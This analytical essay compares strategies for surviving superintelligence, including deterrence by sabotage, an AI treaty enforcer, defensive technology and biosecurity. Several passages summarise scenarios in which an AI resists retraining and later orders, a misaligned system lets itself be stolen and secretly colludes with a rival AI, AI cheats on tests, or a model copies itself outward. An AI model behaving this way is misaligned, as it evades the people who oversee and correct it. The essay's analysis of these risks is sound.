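Delaney estimates an approximately 70 per cent chance that China will expect a superintelligent America to disempower it. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will describe how states behave. This estimate does not cover whether MAIM would then last for years.

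Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make the more basic objection that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are right that states might attack each other's projects even without such a doctrine. But keeping forces ready to attack at short notice makes it easier for states to act on a false alarm.

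### When a losing state prefers to strike

A simple example shows how much depends on whether sabotage works. Suppose one state is ahead of another in developing superintelligence. Each values a continued balance of power at 10, a major war at −40, dominating the other at 20, and being dominated at 0. If the leader races and nobody stops it, it has a 90 per cent chance of becoming dominant.

If the trailing state does nothing, its expected value is 0.1 × 10, or 1. If it strikes, a major war follows with probability *w*. Otherwise the strike either restores the balance or fails and leaves the state where it was. If sabotage always works, striking is worth 10(1 − *w*) − 40*w*, or 10 − 50*w*, which is more than 1 whenever *w* is below 18 per cent. If the leader had only a 30 per cent chance of becoming dominant, the trailing state would strike only if *w* were below 6 per cent.

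Similarly, if the leader expects a strike, it will hold back only when racing is worth less than 10, the value of the existing balance. The table shows when each state's choice supports deterrence.

| Chance that sabotage works | State behind will strike if the risk of war is below | Leader will hold back if the risk of war is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 0% |
| 75% | 14% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 8% |
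| 25% | 5% | 12% |

Deterrence works only if one state would be willing to attempt sabotage and the threat of it would deter the other. In this example, if sabotage always works, both conditions hold at any risk of war up to 18 per cent. If it works half the time, the risk has to be between about 8 and 10 per cent, and nobody could estimate it that precisely. If it works a quarter of the time, no level of risk meets both conditions, because a strike safe enough for one state to attempt would not deter the other. *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player could improve on alone. In this example it can, but only if sabotage is fairly reliable.

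The result also depends on how much the lagging state fears domination. If it valued being dominated at −20, perhaps because its rulers expected to lose power, it would accept a 37 per cent risk of war to launch a strike with a 50 per cent chance of working. This willingness makes its threat more believable, but also makes war more likely if the leading state misjudges it.

Nuclear deterrence is more forgiving. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

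[I + (1 − π)D]/π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth 102 when π is 50 per cent, and 910 when π is 10 per cent. Submarines that are hard to find keep π low, so both sides can afford to wait. The model assumes that nobody could retaliate against the first state to control advanced AI, so waiting offers no such protection.

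A state that is behind can also try to catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a choice between racing and pausing, and finds that the size of the gap between the states matters. The leader may be strong enough to pause, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners on safety. A threat of sabotage would not reduce this temptation unless the leader was also willing to make one.

### A century of deterrence

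Even if MAIM worked at first, a small yearly risk of failure would add up over time. If it had a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking down each year, the expected time to failure would be 200 years, but the chance of at least one breakdown within a century would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. For MAIM to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 per cent or less.

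More powers would probably make matters worse. If each pair of powers had an independent 0.5 per cent yearly risk of a breakdown, the chance of at least one within a century would be 78 per cent with three powers (three pairs) and over 99 per cent with five (ten pairs). Real crises are not independent, and a third power might sometimes mediate, but each additional power could also misjudge what a rival's data centre is doing.

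Not every breakdown of deterrence would be an existential catastrophe. If one in five were, and states restored deterrence after the others, two powers would face an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent a century, which is still far too high for lasting security.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for "some years" until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. If the risk of a breakdown were 0.5 per cent a year, the risk over ten years would be about 5 per cent, which might be acceptable if something better followed.

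Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, prefer to make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" would have the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict through resilience. Mazarr argues that his approach restores the real basis of nuclear peace, that neither side could win by striking first. But his argument assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. If somebody did, the same protections would make their project very hard to stop.

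### The commitment problem

Rival powers could avoid all this if they could agree to share the future and trust each other to keep the agreement. But a state growing stronger can't easily promise not to use its strength later. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and it can cause war even when both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose two powers are competing over a future worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If each has an even chance of winning today, each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split, which gives them 50 each. But suppose one will have a 95 per cent chance of winning in five years. It could then expect 76 from fighting and would be tempted to break the agreement, leaving the other with an expected 4. Unless five years of peace are worth a great deal, the power that will become weaker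 does better to fight now.

*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why ordinary promises would be weak here. A government that breaks its word usually loses other states' cooperation, but a state that dominated the world would have much less to fear from that. Its leaders' intentions might also change once they had the power, so even a sincere promise might not last.

The paper explores stronger commitments the United States could make. It might keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it attacked. It could also build weapons that are physically unable to carry out a first strike. The paper treats both ideas as speculative and very unlikely to win American support today. Losing a number of chips that would matter now might also seem trivial to the United States once its economy had grown enormously. However, rivals may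 not need complete reassurance if they doubt that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, or if they expect to catch up later.

### Consensus-1

AI systems might solve the commitment problem by enforcing a treaty themselves. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese systems jointly design an AI called Consensus-1. Its main purpose is to enforce the treaty between the two countries, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it, so neither government could break the treaty by ordering it to ignore violations.

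In the example above, the weaker power would accept an equal split if it were at least 78 per cent sure that the enforcer would uphold it. It would have to trust the AI that negotiated on its behalf, the finished enforcer, and whatever tools it used to check for hidden instructions. It would also need to know that its rival could not tamper with the hardware.

Suppose each country's AI has a 90 per cent chance of being loyal. If either could secretly corrupt Consensus-1, the chance of an honest enforcer would be 81 per cent, barely enough for the weaker power to sign. If one loyal AI could always detect tampering by the other, that chance would be 99 per cent. Both calculations assume that the two systems fail independently.

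Disloyal systems might also make a deal for themselves. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system that helps design Consensus-1 is misaligned. In a later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a misaligned American system called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and then secretly joins forces with China's leading AI. According to a commenter, the treaty that Consensus-1 enforces in that scenario allows Agent-4 up to a quarter of the resources in space and the Chinese system up to half, and leaves the rest for humans. The treaty prevents a war between the AIs, but it lets systems that nobody chose to put in charge take most of those resources.

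An enforcer strong enough to overrule two superpowers would be a singleton, even if it only upheld the treaty. Rivals can trust Consensus-1 because it resists retraining, but that resistance would also preserve any mistake in the treaty. The founders could let the two governments amend the terms jointly, but then either could block a correction it disliked, and the two could conspire to remove protections for everyone else.

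### Whether the treaty would come in time

The most serious objection is that such a treaty would come too late. States can't safely rely on AI to design the enforcer until they have highly capable systems they can trust. By then the most dangerous part of the race may be over, or one side may be so far ahead that it has no reason to share. In the example, once the stronger power could expect 76 from fighting, it would refuse an equal split, and the weaker power could get at most 24.

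*AI 2027* illustrates how little time there might be. When evidence emerges in the scenario that the leading American system is misaligned, its Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Researchers and executives less worried about the system argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate an "eleventh-hour treaty". Both options seem extreme and unlikely. The scenario presents its more hopeful ending as a plausible way for humans to remain in control, but explicitly does not recommend it as a plan.

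Something else would therefore have to keep the peace until the enforcer was ready. If deterrence had to last ten years during a fast-moving race, with a 2 per cent risk of failure each year, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of failing before then. Less capable AI could help sooner, for example by inspecting data centres, and would not need authority over anyone's army. But AI Frontiers warns that even inspection tools might not exist until the race has passed critical thresholds. States that want an equal treaty would do best to negotiate its terms before either side is clearly winning, and leave only the enforcement to later AI.

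## Defences that outpace attacks

Treaties and threats of sabotage are meant to stop people from attacking. Another strategy is to ensure that attacks would fail. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example from ancient China. The followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

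### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom gave this strategy its modern form, *differential technological development*, in the book *Superintelligence*. According to *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, people usually cite it as a reason to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. Their full paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), names three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, block a threat. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less likely to go wrong. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy sources, do the same job with less danger.

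The approach works only if people can predict which technologies will reduce risk and can influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as a supplement to broader governance.

In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that delaying technology usually does great harm but that AI deserves unusual care. Buterin proposes *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up protective technologies so that defence stays ahead of attack. The "d" can also stand for "decentralised", because Buterin does not want safety to depend on one powerful authority. But decentralisation is not enough by itself. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin warns that a world where attacking is easier than defending is always at risk of catastrophe or of somebody taking power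 as its protector.

### The condition that defence has to meet

Defence can provide existential security only if people deploy an adequate defence against every dangerous capability before anyone who might misuse it can obtain it, and keep doing so as new capabilities appear. A defence is adequate if, with it in place, an attack would be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. The remaining risks must also be small in total.

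The date of deployment matters more than the date of invention. Suppose that terrorists can make a certain weapon from 2030, and that each year without protection carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A defence invented in 2025 but deployed only in 2033 leaves people exposed for three years, with a total risk of 27 per cent, while one invented in 2029 and deployed within months leaves no exposure.

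Defenders often need to know the attack before they can invent the protection. A security researcher may need to build a working attack to find out what needs fixing, and a vaccine maker usually needs to know the pathogen. The danger comes when somebody hostile can use the attack before the protection is in place.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on the world around it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. Similarly, it matters whether somebody builds an effective missile shield before or after many countries have long-range nuclear missiles.

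### Three groups of AI tools

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose using AI to put protections in place sooner. They identify three groups of applications.

The first group would improve people's judgement. AI forecasters could warn of new technologies and their strategic effects, fact-checking systems could show people which claims to trust, and AI help with philosophy might prevent serious moral mistakes. A forecaster with a strong record could also bring rivals' expectations closer together, which might prevent a war caused by one side overestimating the other's progress.

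Another group of defences would help people cooperate. AI negotiators could search through many possible agreements and take account of secrets without revealing them. AI inspectors could check that a country was keeping a treaty without revealing anything else they saw, which would remove one obstacle to opening American data centres to Chinese inspection. Similar systems could look for illegal weapons without exposing people's private lives.

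The remaining applications target specific dangers. AI could automate safety research, protect valuable models from theft, stop customers from ordering the genetic material for a pandemic virus, and detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. Better information security would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers.

Only the third group resembles defence in the ordinary sense. The other two are meant to help people see what protection they need and agree to provide it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the tools for cooperation are risky. A small group could use them to seize and keep power, someone could make a threat more believable by binding themselves to carry it out, and humanity might commit itself to choices it later regrets.

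Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. They think a few weeks or months is more realistic for the most profitable tools, and perhaps years for neglected ones. They suggest several ways to do it:

- Collect specialised training data and create tests that measure success. For example, a set of past mistakes in decision-making could help train a system to spot new ones.
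- Build software around existing models that helps them do a particular task, even if the next generation will make it obsolete.
- Persuade AI companies and governments to devote computing power to the tool.
- Remove other obstacles, such as a poor interface, weak privacy protection or users' lack of trust.

A developer can usually do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk focus on such tools now, and more than half later.

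They also argue that a small speed-up could make a large difference by putting a defence ahead of the threat it counters. This depends on how soon attackers strike. If the risk is a steady 10 per cent a year, bringing a defence forward by three months reduces the total risk by two or three percentage points, whether or not the defence then arrives before the threat. But if a misaligned AI would strike as soon as it could, a defence that arrived one day late would be useless, so a speed-up would help only if it put the defence ahead of the threat.

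### HAWK: a flaw found before deployment

Two cases from 2026 show how AI is changing the contest between attack and defence in software. The first concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way to prove that information comes from its stated source. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

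On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, had found a much faster attack on HAWK. The model took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics to reduce the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security the designers intended.

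The designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew HAWK from the competition. Nobody was using it yet, so there was nothing to replace. If governments and companies had already adopted it, a criminal group with $100,000 might have found the same weakness.

HAWK's designers do not think the attack on it required AI. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), one of them, Leo Ducas, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close and a human reached similar results later that week. The attack is therefore weaker evidence that AI can find weaknesses experts cannot, but it is still good evidence that defenders can use AI to test a design before anyone relies on it.

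Checking the results may become the slowest step. Anthropic also used Claude to speed up an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method whose full version remains unbroken. Claude found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### PHP: a race to patch the web

Defenders have much less time when a flaw is in software that people already use. In 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker in the right conditions run code on a website's server without logging in.

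The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how its developers found and fixed the flaws. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports when the first attacks began, and Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers a later round of fixes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
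| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit through an OpenAI programme |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could use the flaw |
| 17 October | First known attempts to attack |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers leak online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix |

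The delay before August, which the PHP Foundation calls a "structural failure", came more from difficulty deploying a repair than from difficulty inventing one. PHP's security team had devised several possible repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and the team, which made decisions by consensus, could not agree on one. Nobody had yet shown that an attack would work, so other problems seemed more urgent.

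The fix took 71 days after the August reports arrived, even though several people worked on it full time and eventually around the clock. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret because AI can quickly turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack. Many websites went offline as a precaution before the patches came out.

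OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the PHP2Shell flaws before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That may be true, but attackers were using the flaws four days before the patches were public. The attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, according to Whittaker (2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). One group, reportedly linked to China, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government (Corvin 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*).

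PHP therefore did not meet the condition of having a defence in place first, but the damage seems to have been much smaller than many feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* supports this view, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker thinks coordinated disclosure worked, because the largest web hosts got patches before the public did, but he also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. A flaw that was easier to exploit might have caused far more damage in the same four days. Many servers also remained unpatched after the release.

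Judging by the 71 days, a head start of a few months with a new model, the most that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, may give defenders just enough time to fix one serious flaw in one program. It is not nearly enough time to redesign a power grid or protect a population from a new disease.

### Why biology is slower

A software company can copy a patch to a million computers at almost no cost, but protection against a pathogen usually has to be manufactured, delivered and used. For example, scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Testing and production then took most of the year, and billions of people waited longer still. AI could speed up vaccine design, but that was already the quickest step, and AI can't make trial volunteers' immune systems respond sooner.

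*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Amodei's view that biology has "an asymmetry between attack and defense". A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to organise protection for each person or building. The essay also argues for building defences, because governments will find it hard to regulate small machines that make DNA. Somebody who used one to create a virus would struggle to cause a pandemic if everybody could quickly get vaccines and treatments.

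Detecting an outbreak early makes every other defence more useful. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. If infections double every three days, responding two weeks earlier means facing about 4% as many cases. But a warning does not stop an outbreak unless people have the means to respond, and a virus that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms might already be in many countries by the time it is detected.

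Respirators and clean air can work against a virus that nobody has identified, so people can prepare these defences years in advance. A standard N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles from the air that passes through it, although a poor fit lets air in around the edges. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can reduce the amount of live virus in a room.

These defences also help only where people use them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, air cleaning halves transmission in the places that have it, and respirators cut the remaining transmission by 40 per cent. If every indoor space has clean air, each case leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. If air cleaning covers only the places where half of transmission would normally happen, each case leads to 1.35 new ones. After ten rounds of infection,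 100 cases would become about 35 in the first scenario and about 2,000 in the second.

Supplying this equipment could take years. At 10 million reusable respirators a month, factories would need more than eight years to equip a billion people. Governments could start with nurses, power workers and others whose absence would make a pandemic much worse. Air cleaning would take longer to roll out because workers have to install it building by building. Defenders in biology therefore need to start long before they know what the attack will be, whereas software defenders can sometimes wait until a specific flaw is found.

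### Who pays, and who else can use the tools

Companies underinvest in defences that mainly protect other people. Big technology firms rely on the programming language PHP, but Whittaker complains that they don't pay their share of its costs. AI is also adding to the work of PHP's security team, which since July has published 15 real flaws and examined more than 100 reports that were duplicates, invalid or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision.

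The same problem affects air cleaning. An office owner who pays for it also protects the families of the people who work there, but those families pay the owner nothing for it. Public money could fill this gap, as it did for PHP's 2024 security audit. Governments could also require clean air in new buildings, as they require fire exits, although old buildings would take much longer to improve.

Many defensive tools are useful to attackers too. A model that finds flaws for PHP's developers can also find them for criminals, and attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong with the old version. Attacks on PHP became widespread soon after the patches came out. Giving trusted defenders the best models first can help, but someone must decide whom to trust, and the advantage ends when others get similar models.

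Respirators are much less useful to an attacker than a system for designing viruses. But a country that had protected its own people from a disease might be more willing to use that disease as a weapon. Defences are therefore safest when everyone has them, which is one reason to share them with rivals.

### Attacks with no defence

Some technologies might allow attacks that nobody can block, which Nielsen calls "dominant" recipes for ruin. The extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which Nielsen considers implausible. A more plausible one is a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and hard to contain. In biology, researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work produced a virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. The worry is that somebody could modify smallpox in the same way to defeat the existing vaccine. Respirators might still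 work against such a virus, but not against every conceivable weapon.

Speeding up defensive research cannot protect against a weapon if no defence against it is possible. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such a weapon is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that somebody eventually uses it to cause an existential catastrophe. Even perfect protection against everything else would leave a 10 per cent risk. Reducing that risk would require people to avoid discovering the weapon or to stop anyone from building it.

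### When AI is the attacker

A misaligned superintelligence would be harder to defend against than a terrorist because it could choose among many kinds of attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that it would need to win in only one area sufficient for takeover. If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of holding each of five such areas, and the outcomes were independent, they would have only a 77 per cent chance of holding all five. Defenders would also have to obey laws that a hostile AI could ignore.

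The essay recommends several layers of defence, so that an attack that gets through one may fail at the next. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would together let through one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same AI model, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the attacker can turn that model against its owners, the chance of an attack getting through rises to about 2.1 per cent, some twenty times higher. Using different models would help only if they did not share that weakness.

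Defenders would need trustworthy AI to keep up with a superintelligent attacker, so defence cannot replace the alignment condition. Alignment would not be enough either, because a dictator or a doomsday cult could attack with perfectly obedient AI, as Nielsen warns.

### Part of a theory of victory

Defence could be a complete theory of victory only if every serious attack had a practical defence, dangerous capabilities arrived slowly enough for people to deploy that defence, and defenders had AI systems they could trust. Nobody knows whether these conditions will hold, so a plan that relied on defence alone would fail Katzke and Bullock's requirement to work in every plausible scenario.

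Defence is still a valuable part of almost any other plan. A halt to AI development would give governments time to install physical defences that take years to put in place, and those defences would make it less dangerous if the halt later collapsed. Better information security would make it harder to evade a treaty by using a stolen model. Much of this work would also be useful even if the rest of the plan failed, which is an advantage over a strategy such as an AI Leviathan. Cleaner air, for example, would prevent ordinary infections even if nobody ever released an engineered virus.

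Defence could also reduce the need for the universal surveillance that Bostrom considers. If respirators, clean air and rapid vaccines made most engineered pandemics survivable, governments could concentrate on the few pathogens that would still be catastrophic. They could watch fewer laboratories and tolerate more mistakes. The powers needed to control the remaining dangers might then be small enough for other institutions to keep in check.

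## Choosing policies when the right route is uncertain

Cleaner air would save lives whichever route to security people took, but few policies are so easy to choose. Widening America's lead in AI, for example, would help the United States impose safety on the rest of the world but could destroy a balance between AI powers. Governments have to decide on such policies now, before anybody knows which route will work.

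Asking experts does not settle the matter. In 2026, CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, surveyed 350 specialists about who would have advanced AI in 2035 and who would govern it. They disagreed on almost everything, but agreed that nobody was prepared. In interviews conducted for OpenAI with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) found AI's future unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of international security.

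### Two comparisons of strategies

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine broad views of how the world might get through the transition to powerful AI. They give each vision what they describe as subjective ratings for feasibility and three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war over AI, and a seizure of power by a small group. According to BlueDot's course guide *Visions of Victory*, the visions differ mainly in whether governments or private companies control AI, and in whether development is centralised or spread among many developers.

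Rating the risks separately is sensible, because an average can hide one very large risk. Suppose a balanced plan carries a 20 per cent risk of each of three disasters, while a lopsided plan carries risks of 5, 5 and 50 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent in both plans. But if the risks are independent, the balanced plan has a 51 per cent chance of avoiding all three disasters and the lopsided plan only 45 per cent.

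Delaney and colleagues also ask which policies are worth having under most of the visions. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of them. A bigger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Delaney and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between visions to factual questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states.

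The other way to compare strategies is to test them against several possible futures, as Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends. Researchers from the same group considered three strategies, none of which relies mainly on deterrence. Under *cooperative development*, governments regulate AI so that trustworthy developers stay ahead and use aligned systems to defend everyone else. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position. A *global moratorium* halts or slows the most advanced work to gain time.

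The table shows roughly which strategy they prefer, depending on how hard alignment is and how soon AI can fully replace a remote worker.

| Time left | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | A stronger form of cooperative development | Moratorium |
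| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

Cooperation and defence both take time. Defence is slow because a whole society has to adopt protective technology, while an attacker needs only one working weapon. Cooperative development is therefore less promising when little time is left. If alignment is very hard, racing is pointless because no winner could control the result. When time is extremely short, the researchers lean towards a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy, because misuse and war would still be dangerous.

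These preferences are judgements. The researchers assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. Someone who expects strategic advantage to cause a world war should still oppose it if alignment is easy, but less strongly. The table also does not account for governments' willingness to adopt each strategy, which the researchers think would be highest for cooperative development and lowest for a moratorium.

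A bigger limitation is that nobody choosing a strategy knows how hard alignment is. Suppose that a race for strategic advantage has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if alignment is easy and an 80 per cent chance if it is very hard. Suppose also that a moratorium has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe either way, because it might collapse. The race is then safer only if the chance that alignment is very hard is below about 21 per cent. A government that thinks alignment is probably easy could therefore still be safer with the moratorium.

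### Amadori's three filters

Amadori argues in *The Three Filters* that almost every plan for surviving superintelligence fails to deal with at least one of three dangers: all-out war between nuclear powers, misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a nightmarish singleton ruled by whoever controls the AI.

Amadori thinks the same competitive pressure lies behind all three. Superintelligence would give its owner an unbeatable advantage, so every competitor is tempted to take one more shortcut, which probably won't cause a catastrophe and might win the race. Competitors stop taking shortcuts only when the danger frightens even the least careful of them.

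Amadori thinks a superpower that was losing the race would go well beyond spying and sabotage. If its rival had hardened its data centres, the losing side might attack the rival's electrical grid, back a coup or invade.

Competition would also make AI only as safe as it must be for people to use it. Programmers will put up with an AI that sometimes cheats on its tests if they usually catch it. Companies can fix common failures of this kind, but they will not yet have seen the rare ones, or those that arise when AI first takes over AI research.

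Amadori predicts that if a careful company did solve alignment, its government would take over the project before it finished, or a foreign power would steal it. Even a robust democracy would probably treat superintelligence as a national security emergency and leave it to the military, where democratic oversight is weaker.

Suppose humanity had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each filter, given that it got through the others. Its chance of getting through all three would be 12.5 per cent, and solving alignment completely would raise this only to 25 per cent. Even 25 per cent may be too high, because progress on alignment could make tyranny more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which misaligned AI may disempower humanity, while aligned AI gives unparalleled power to the few people who control it.

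Amadori is right that a plan that addresses only one of these dangers is incomplete. The stronger claim, that nearly every plan fails, depends on confident predictions about how people will behave. The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly for four years and built its own bomb rather than starting a war. Superintelligence might seem more threatening than the atomic bomb did, but the Soviet response is still a reason to doubt that a losing superpower is almost bound to attack.

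Amadori also claims that all alignment research improves AI's capabilities, usually more than it improves safety. Amadori's reason is that capabilities are easier to measure, so machines can improve them quickly, while people have to judge each change meant to improve safety. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers is evidence against the general claim, but it measured success by benchmark scores, and Amadori's worry is about the parts of safety that no benchmark measures.

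*All Watched Over* (2026) agrees that power could become concentrated in a singleton by default but denies that this is inevitable, because people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to balance efficiency, safety and individual autonomy. This is a fair reply to fatalism, but those choices would be much harder to make once one project was far ahead.

### Does Amadori's own plan pass?

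Amadori's preferred plan requires both wide public awareness of what superintelligence would mean and enough international coordination to stop or slow progress towards it, backed by mutual monitoring and deterrence. Amadori works for ControlAI, which pursues this plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) similarly concludes that only an Off Switch, probably followed by a halt, avoids unacceptable risk.

If the coordination worked, the plan would deal with all three dangers better than a race would. But it could also fail against each one. A country that suspected secret research might still attack, and a halt might collapse before anybody had solved alignment. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that a verified slowdown would give the American and Chinese governments real-time monitoring of all computing power, which the reader found at least as frightening as superintelligence. That comparison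 goes too far if the alternative is extinction, but either government could use the monitoring to tighten its rule.

In Amadori's own account of war, governments start racing when they realise what superintelligence could do, so raising awareness also carries a risk. If governments learn this before they can check on one another, a campaign to inform them could start the race it is meant to prevent. But public understanding could also create the support an agreement needs, so it would be wise to develop verification methods while raising awareness.

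The plan must therefore get through the same three filters as any other. It has the advantage of acting on the competition behind all of them, but its main weakness is feasibility, which is not one of the filters. Amadori adds that getting through all three would not guarantee a good future, partly because human preferences might change beyond recognition.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shows what a less absolute version might look like. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread power widely and keep the process reversible. But only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so a slowdown of this kind would still put great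 strain on the governments responsible for it.

### Five policies on four routes

A policy can be worth adopting even if nobody agrees on the whole plan. The table gives a rough judgement of how five policies would affect each of the main routes to security.

| Policy | Agreed halt | Single authority | Balance between AI powers | Defence ahead of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security at AI developers | Helps: thieves can't use a stolen model to evade the limit | Helps: the leader keeps control of its models | Mixed: less theft, but rivals see less and find sabotage harder | Helps: defenders can use new models first |
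| Chip tracking | Essential | Helps: reveals rival projects | Mostly helps: fewer false alarms, but easier targeting | Helps a little: shows who could build dangerous models |
| Research on verification | Essential | Helps if states create the authority by agreement | Helps: states can check promises | Helps a little: states can share defensive tools more safely |
| Widening the US lead | Mixed: may bring China to the table or make Washington refuse | Helps an American-led authority, harms one based on general agreement | Harms | Mixed: more time to prepare, but a stronger reason for rivals to race |
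| Funding defensive AI | Helps: a collapse would be less dangerous | Helps a little: fewer threats to police | Mostly helps, unless it makes one side feel safe to attack | Essential |

Protecting models from theft looks worthwhile on almost every route, because theft leaves a developer with fewer choices. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a new model can delay its release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government or a criminal group already has a copy.

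The main exception is deterrence, which relies on states being able to see and disrupt each other's projects. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh worries that data centres able to resist attacks by states could hide a sudden acceleration in AI research, since "bad security is kind of like transparency". Companies that expect their models to be stolen also have less reason to push ahead. Governments could reduce these problems by combining strong security with access for agreed inspectors. Leaving the models easy to steal would expose them to criminals as well as worried rivals.

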